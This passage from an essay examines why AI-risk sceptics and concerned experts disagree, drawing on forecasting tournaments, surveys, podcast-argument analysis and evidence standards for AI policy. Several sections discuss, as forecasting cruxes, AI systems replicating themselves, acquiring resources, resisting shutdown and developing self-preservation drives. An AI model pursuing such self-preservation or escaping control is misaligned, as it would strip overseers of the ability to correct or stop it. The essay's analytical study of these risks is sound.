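The groups' defaults differed partly because they used different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The institute also asked the participants to find short-term cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer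 to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The sceptics gave this finding only a 1 per cent chance, while the concerned group gave it 25 per cent. If it happened, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would be 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The concerned group's would be 25 per cent instead of about 23 per cent, partly because they had already given the finding a substantial chance. The concerned group's odds would then be 33 times the sceptics', compared with nearly 300 times if there were no such finding by 2030. The finding would bring the groups much closer, but the sceptics could not consistently have thought it likely, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can't think there is more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising this to 1 per cent.

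The sceptics would not have reacted so strongly to every demonstration. Another question was about demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the technical term for Omohundro and Bostrom's idea of convergent goals. The concerned group put the chance of a positive answer at 65 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 14 per cent. A positive answer would have raised the sceptics' risk estimate only from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent and left the concerned group's unchanged.

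Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations may affect what they imagine a "yes" answer would look like. When asked whether an AI will resist being switched off, a concerned participant may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that happens to fit the wording. If so, they disagree about what the same evidence would mean, as Clara and Hugo would if Hugo suspected the dealer of hiding opinions.

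The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk, and one of the best questions for the concerned group was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Each group would learn most from people like its own members. The two sides lack anyone whose word both would accept, like the religious leader with geological training in Melchior's example.

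The project suggests that the dispute is partly about standards of evidence, since the groups gave theoretical arguments different weights. But the sceptics' standard still lets them learn from evidence from METR. People could test that standard by collecting old predictions based on long theoretical arguments and counting how many came true. The two groups would first have to agree on which arguments to include, and the concerned participants could reply that no past case is similar enough to AI.

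### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a simpler explanation, that many sceptics are unfamiliar with AI safety research. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and their familiarity with several technical terms.

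The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control and thought others overstated the risks. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. These seem to be the views of intelligence behind the public dispute, but the clusters are loose. Of the respondents, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

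Only 21 per cent of respondents said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15 per cent thought we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

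Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first. About 9 per cent of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the survey, and this group alone could produce much of the correlation between familiarity and worry. His explanation also doesn't easily fit the superforecasters in the institute's project, who spent weeks learning the arguments and stayed at around 0.1 per cent.

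Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of powerful technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. People's opinions changed little after reading them. Field takes this as a sign of stable worldviews, but only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, and a passage that takes under five minutes to read probably wouldn't change many people's views on the future of humanity.

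Field relates his clusters to the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, based on problems in existing systems, and a philosophy approach, based on thought experiments about very advanced ones. These approaches differ in method, but all nine of Field's statements were about AI and the value of safety work, not about what counts as good evidence. The signs of a disagreement over evidence come from comments that some participants added. One complained that the passage they had read contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said that nobody can use trends to predict the future. Someone who believes this would not be persuaded by a chart of AI progress, even if they accepted all the data in it.

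### Sorting the premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what people say when nobody is trying to get them to agree. They used AI models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI from 2018 to 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into five types: claims about present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. The models also filled in premises that a speaker seemed to take for granted. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

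For existential risk, the models compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of them. The models then looked for root divergences, which are conflicting claims that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root divergences |
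|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

The two columns differ because the speakers disagreed much more often than average about how things work and what will happen, and less often than average about current facts and values. Values and definitions made up a larger share of the disagreement in their arguments about AI companions, though the sample was too small to be sure of this.

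The table is good evidence that the dispute over existential risk isn't mainly moral. It can't show how far the dispute is about evidential standards, because none of the five types covers claims about what counts as evidence, although Koçak and colleagues call the types "collectively exhaustive". If a guest said that long theoretical arguments are a poor guide to the future, the models would have to classify this as one of the five types, probably as a factual or causal claim.

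In one of their examples, LeCun argued on the podcast that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep control of a superintelligent AI forever, replied that there is no second chance with existential risks. The models classified this as a factual disagreement about whether the historical pattern applies to risks from which humanity couldn't recover. But Yampolskiy can accept everything LeCun says about the past. They disagree about whether past technologies belong in the same reference class as superintelligence, and more historical evidence wouldn't settle that.

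The results also depend on who appeared on the podcast and what they felt they needed to say. Most of the paired speakers never debated each other, so they had no chance to explain or concede anything. Koçak and colleagues point out that the institute's project, where opponents did meet, also found that causal models and forecasts mattered more than morality. They don't mention that the project also found different attitudes to theoretical arguments among the opponents.

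### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

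The specialists were closer on the olympiad, but the overall scores give little reason to prefer either group's view of the risk. Even a clear winner would not settle the matter, because someone can be good at predicting test results and bad at predicting what powerful systems will do. Both sides can also fit the surprise to their existing views. Concerned people may say that AI is arriving sooner than expected, which leaves less time to make it safe, while sceptics may say that AI systems can now do remarkable mathematics and have not destroyed humanity.

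Scores for old forecasts don't show whether anyone has since changed their mind about the risk, but participants in the 2023 project said in advance how much some events would change their estimates. One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20 per cent chance and the concerned group 10 per cent. OpenAI's proofs of 2026 may already have settled the question, depending on its exact terms. By the participants' own forecasts, a positive answer should leave the sceptics' estimate of the risk at 0.12 per cent instead of 0.10, and the concerned group's at 20 per cent instead of about 24. An achievement that both groups thought unlikely would therefore change their estimates little, just as the olympiad result barely favoured Yudkowsky or Christiano.

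The question about METR was still open in early October 2026, as far as public reports show. The closest event was the July break-in at Hugging Face, but a break-in doesn't show that AI systems can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The wording is loose enough that the two groups could dispute even a positive result. A system might count as avoiding shutdown if it rented computers from several companies, so that some copies survived when one company closed its account, or it might have to break into private data centres and hide there, which would be much harder. A sceptic who expected the harder version might see little reason to change their forecast if METR reported the easier one. The two groups would have to agree on the wording in advance for the answer to count equally for both.

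### How much evidence a law needs

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before most of these questions are settled. The disagreement over probabilities may matter less to these decisions than it seems. One of the institute's sceptics wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, because both are far too high. With 8 billion people alive, even a 1 per cent chance amounts to 48 million expected deaths.

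Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They pointed out that forecasters lack a reference class or a precise model, and that a good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone's estimates of very rare events are accurate. If one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, another gives each 0.12 per cent, and none happens, the result favours the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 2.4. Records could separate forecasts as far apart as 20 and 0.12 per cent much faster, but only on questions similar to the one about AI, and people disagree about which questions those are.

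This is a good reason not to write a single probability into law, though it doesn't favour inaction. Governments can choose measures that are useful across a wide range of probabilities, such as the better defences Narayanan and Kapoor want for hospitals and power grids.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce it, for instance by encouraging companies to test models before release and protecting outside researchers who examine them. They acknowledged that it is hard to decide what counts as credible evidence, and that the norms vary across policy areas.

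Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before regulating. They compared calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They thought regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and discuss the risks.

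The comparison with tobacco is partly convincing. AI companies may gain from delay, as the tobacco companies that employed Little stood to, and they control much of the evidence about their own systems. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes comparable to the thousands of lung cancer deaths that doctors could count. Lawmakers who want to act on catastrophic risk therefore have to give some weight to theoretical arguments or warning signs from weaker systems, and the sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about how much weight the arguments deserve.

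The two papers recommend similar first steps, because a law that requires testing and disclosure is useful whichever side is right. They leave open what a government should do if the evidence remains limited. A policy brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that each risk will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The brief expresses the answers as belief, the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility, the share that does not contradict it. If the evidence gives 10 per cent support to a catastrophe and 30 per cent support to there being none, the belief is 10 per cent and the plausibility is 70 per cent. The gap of 60 percentage points measures the remaining uncertainty.

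Asking how likely a catastrophe is, and separately how strong the evidence for that estimate is, distinguishes two sceptics who both put the chance at 0.1 per cent. One has strong evidence that AI will be safe, while the other has seen no good evidence either way and assumes that the world will carry on as usual. The second sceptic has more reason to want research and precautions. But asking both questions doesn't remove the dispute over evidential standards, since a concerned participant would count a long theoretical argument as evidence for a catastrophe and a sceptic might not.

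Lawmakers could avoid part of this dispute by passing a law that takes effect only if evaluators make a finding like the one in the METR question. A sceptic who gives the finding a 1 per cent chance should expect such a law to impose very little burden. The concerned participants would be less satisfied, because they put the risk of a catastrophe at about 23 per cent even if nobody makes the finding by 2030.
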